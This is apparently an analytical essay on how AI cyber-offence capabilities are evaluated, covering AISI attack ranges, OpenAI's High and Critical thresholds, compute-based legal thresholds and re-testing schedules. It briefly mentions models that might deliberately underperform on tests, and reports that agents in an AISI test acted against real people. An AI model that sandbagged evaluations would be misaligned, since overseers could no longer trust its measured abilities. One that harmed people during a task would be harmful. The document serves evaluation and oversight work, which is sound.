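One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task at least sometimes. Evaluators still need to check that the model didn't cheat and how closely the task resembles real conditions. The Last Ones test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

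A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. That alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models would differ by at least three runs about a quarter of the time. The later version also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never finished.

Ruling a capability out takes far more evidence than showing that a model has it. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker can keep trying. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Those failures count only if the testers used a good harness and a large budget, and had reason to think the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. Weak results in trials with people, such as the biology trial with novices, have the same problem.

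A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial control systems, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. AISI rightly declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems.

Measuring partial progress gives better warning than counting finished runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, so a count of finished runs would have given no warning, but the model completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April.

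AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) quotes the institute as saying it had expected the range to stay difficult for some time. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a figure of just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run.

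AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the models' abilities, since a better harness or a larger budget could only help. It is less clear that the results are a floor for attacks on real companies, because the range had no human defenders, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

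### From "High" to "Critical" at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. In cybersecurity, a model rated High removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target. A Critical model can develop attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release.

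In November 2025 OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold but expected models to reach it soon. It released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests used to warn that a model might have reached High: professional-level hacking contests, real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary for High but not sufficient, because none of the tests includes a defended target.

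GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. Sam Altman left out this uncertainty when he wrote publicly that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough for High, but the margin may have been thin on the web-application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency. The two models scored 87% and 90%. With 34 problems and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts, which could easily be luck. This uncertainty is tolerable in an alarm, since missing a real danger could do much more harm than adding some unnecessary safeguards. Similarly, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a cautious model doesn't look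 incapable.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, 25 days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold.

For that final step, OpenAI had expert-led assessments as well as benchmark scores. In those assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Such a demonstration can show that a model has a capability, which a high score on an easier test can't. But OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the public account describes two. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has more evidence or applied its definition cautiously.

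### Compute as a legal stand-in

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute as their threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

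The main argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. Nobody can test the hacking skills of a model that doesn't exist yet, but a company that has reserved its chips can calculate roughly how many operations they will perform. The EU can therefore require developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed its compute threshold. Compute also means the same thing for every developer, and a high threshold excludes small companies and most universities.

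A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 10²⁴ about two years later. At tenfold a year this takes one year, and at MIRI's 57-fold catch-up rate about seven months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, training an equally good model with mid-2023 methods would have exceeded that threshold, taking more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

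Inference compute creates a second gap, because a bigger token budget lets a model do more without adding to the training total. California's threshold counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the extra compute a user needs to run the finished model for longer.

These are good reasons not to treat 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons not to use compute to decide who has to run tests. A model slightly above the threshold gets a proper evaluation, whether it turns out to be capable or harmless. The serious failures are capable models below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such models individually and can change the threshold, but it has to notice them first. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity lacks the main advantage of compute, which is that a developer can choose it before training. The developer can only predict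 perplexity.

### What the rules require on re-testing

The first company rules also relied on effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. In its original framework for guarding against catastrophic risks, OpenAI (2023) promised new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase and set the warning threshold a sixfold increase below the danger level.

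Anthropic's rule called for a test each time effective compute quadrupled, with testing and any response finished before the increase reached sixfold. The schedule therefore depended on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers still can't agree on. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute quadruples about every six months, and the rule would have left just under two months to finish testing and respond. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the rule would have meant a test about every four months and left five weeks.

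Reasoning models made the multiples less useful, because developers could improve a model substantially without a big new training run. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it gave this as its reason for moving to automated tests that it can run more often. Anthropic had added a time limit in 2024, which also required a new assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation.

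The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further on forecasting. Signatories have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and state their assumptions. They also have to define points at which they will run lighter tests, for example after a certain time or amount of training compute.

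OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it meets the code and California's law, lists risk tiers but gives no dates for reaching them. OpenAI commits to applying safety margins but does not state their size, so outsiders cannot check whether its test intervals are short enough. It does commit to treating the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

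Every six months, OpenAI decides whether the risk report for its most capable models needs an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model is similarly safe or safer. Six months is a long time by OpenAI's own record, since the company went from treating a model as High to being unable to rule out Critical in that time. The lighter tests could be used between these reviews, but OpenAI says only that it "may" run them when it updates a model or thinks the risk has changed.

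OpenAI's newer practice is stricter. In August the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*). By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). When capabilities jump suddenly, reviews at each stage work better than reviews on a fixed calendar because they happen before more people get access to the model.

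Any schedule also needs slack for interruptions. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its own tests acted against real people, and could resume most testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a fourfold margin lasts about nine months, so a two-month pause uses up about a fifth of it.
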